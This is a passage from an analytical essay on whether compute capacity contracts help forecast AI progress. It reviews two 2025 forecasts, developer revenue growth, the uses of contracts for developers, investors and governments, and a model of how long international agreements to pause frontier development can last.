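The right-hand columns are probably closer to the truth for efficiency, because researchers disagree about the underlying rate of improvement and not just about next year's. For compute, they are too pessimistic. An error of a factor of 1.8, repeated every year for seven years, would compound to a factor of about 60, and limited supplies of chips and money would stop a developer from getting that far ahead of a sensible forecast.

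If the errors are independent, using contracts reduces the typical forecast error on a log scale by about 18% at one year, 14% at three years and 6% at seven. Contracts signed in 2026 are therefore very little help in forecasting what AI will be like in 2033, even though some will still be running.

### How two forecasts from 2025 turned out

In their 2025 model, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assumed that until 2028 OpenAI's research compute would keep growing at about its past rate and the time horizon, their measure of capability, would keep doubling every seven months. The compute assumption has held up well, since OpenAI's electric power has kept growing at about its old rate. But the time horizon has recently doubled almost twice as often as they assumed, so a year of real progress covered nearly two years of the forecast.

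By the worked example's assumptions, progress at twice the usual pace means that a forecast of effective compute is off by a factor of 12 after one year. If physical compute grew at its usual rate, all of that error comes from efficiency, defined broadly enough to include reasoning training. If the typical error were a factor of 2, one this large would be extremely rare. But problems with how METR measures difficulty may account for part of the error, and one bad year isn't enough to establish the typical error.

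In the other forecast, Epoch AI expected longer lead times to slow both the growth of developers' compute and the pace of AI progress. Instead, OpenAI's compute spending after one year was about 1.4 times what even the forecast's starting growth rate implied, and progress sped up on most measures. Both errors were underestimates, as one would expect if compute matters, but the extra compute was too small to explain the acceleration by itself.

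Neither forecast relied on capacity contracts, so they don't directly test whether contracts improve forecasts, but they suggest that in 2025 compute was already easier to predict than the time horizon. A forecaster who had read every contract could have corrected Epoch's growth rate for compute, but the contracts would have given them no extra reason to double the predicted growth rate of the time horizon.

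Revenue has been at least as hard to predict as capability. You and Bye calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5-fold by August 2026, to an annual rate of $105 billion. They had thought it natural to expect growth to slow as the companies got bigger. Since developers order compute mainly to meet demand, their mistakes about future revenue carry over into predictions of AI progress based on those orders.

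### Developers, investors and governments

Advance commitments narrow developers' own forecasts the most, because developers already know much of what outsiders have to guess. Anthropic knows what its small training runs suggest about larger ones, how it plans to divide its chips and which supplier is running late. Once it also has a delivery date, it can schedule a particular run for a particular month. It knows much less about future customer demand. Amodei described a "hellish demand prediction problem", in which a company that underestimates demand has high profits but no compute left for research.

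Investors can now predict Anthropic's costs quite well, at least for a year or two, but its profit also depends on revenue. According to Parekh, Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue more than doubled in that later quarter and grew 45% in the next. The company expects growth to slow further, and a fixed bill makes any mistake about revenue more expensive. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* wanted to know how much of the capacity for 2027 and 2028 was under contract, how much was under construction, when it would have power, and what late projects would cost. The answers would help investors judge whether Anthropic can meet demand, but not whether its next model will be better than OpenAI's.

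Governments preparing for more capable models often need to know the earliest date at which someone could train one, more than they need a central forecast. Chip supply and delivery schedules are fairly good evidence of that date. International agreements also depend more on how soon something could happen than on a central forecast. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause frontier development while their compute keeps doubling every six months. If the country that is behind secretly broke the agreement at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. After two years, it would need less than 6 months because it would have far more chips. In this example, monitoring becomes too expensive to sustain the agreement after about 19 months, or about 32 months if monitoring costs half as much.

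These dates depend on invented payoffs and an illustrative calibration. The mechanism is more convincing than the numbers, and it gives governments a reason to track compute even if they can't predict capability well. Gan's model also assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, so a government that misjudged a rival's research compute by a factor of 1.8 would misjudge its pace by a factor of only about 1.3. But information about a rival's compute is hard to get. US officials can read Anthropic's share prospectus and could demand the redacted prices and quantities, but they have no such access to Chinese developers' orders.
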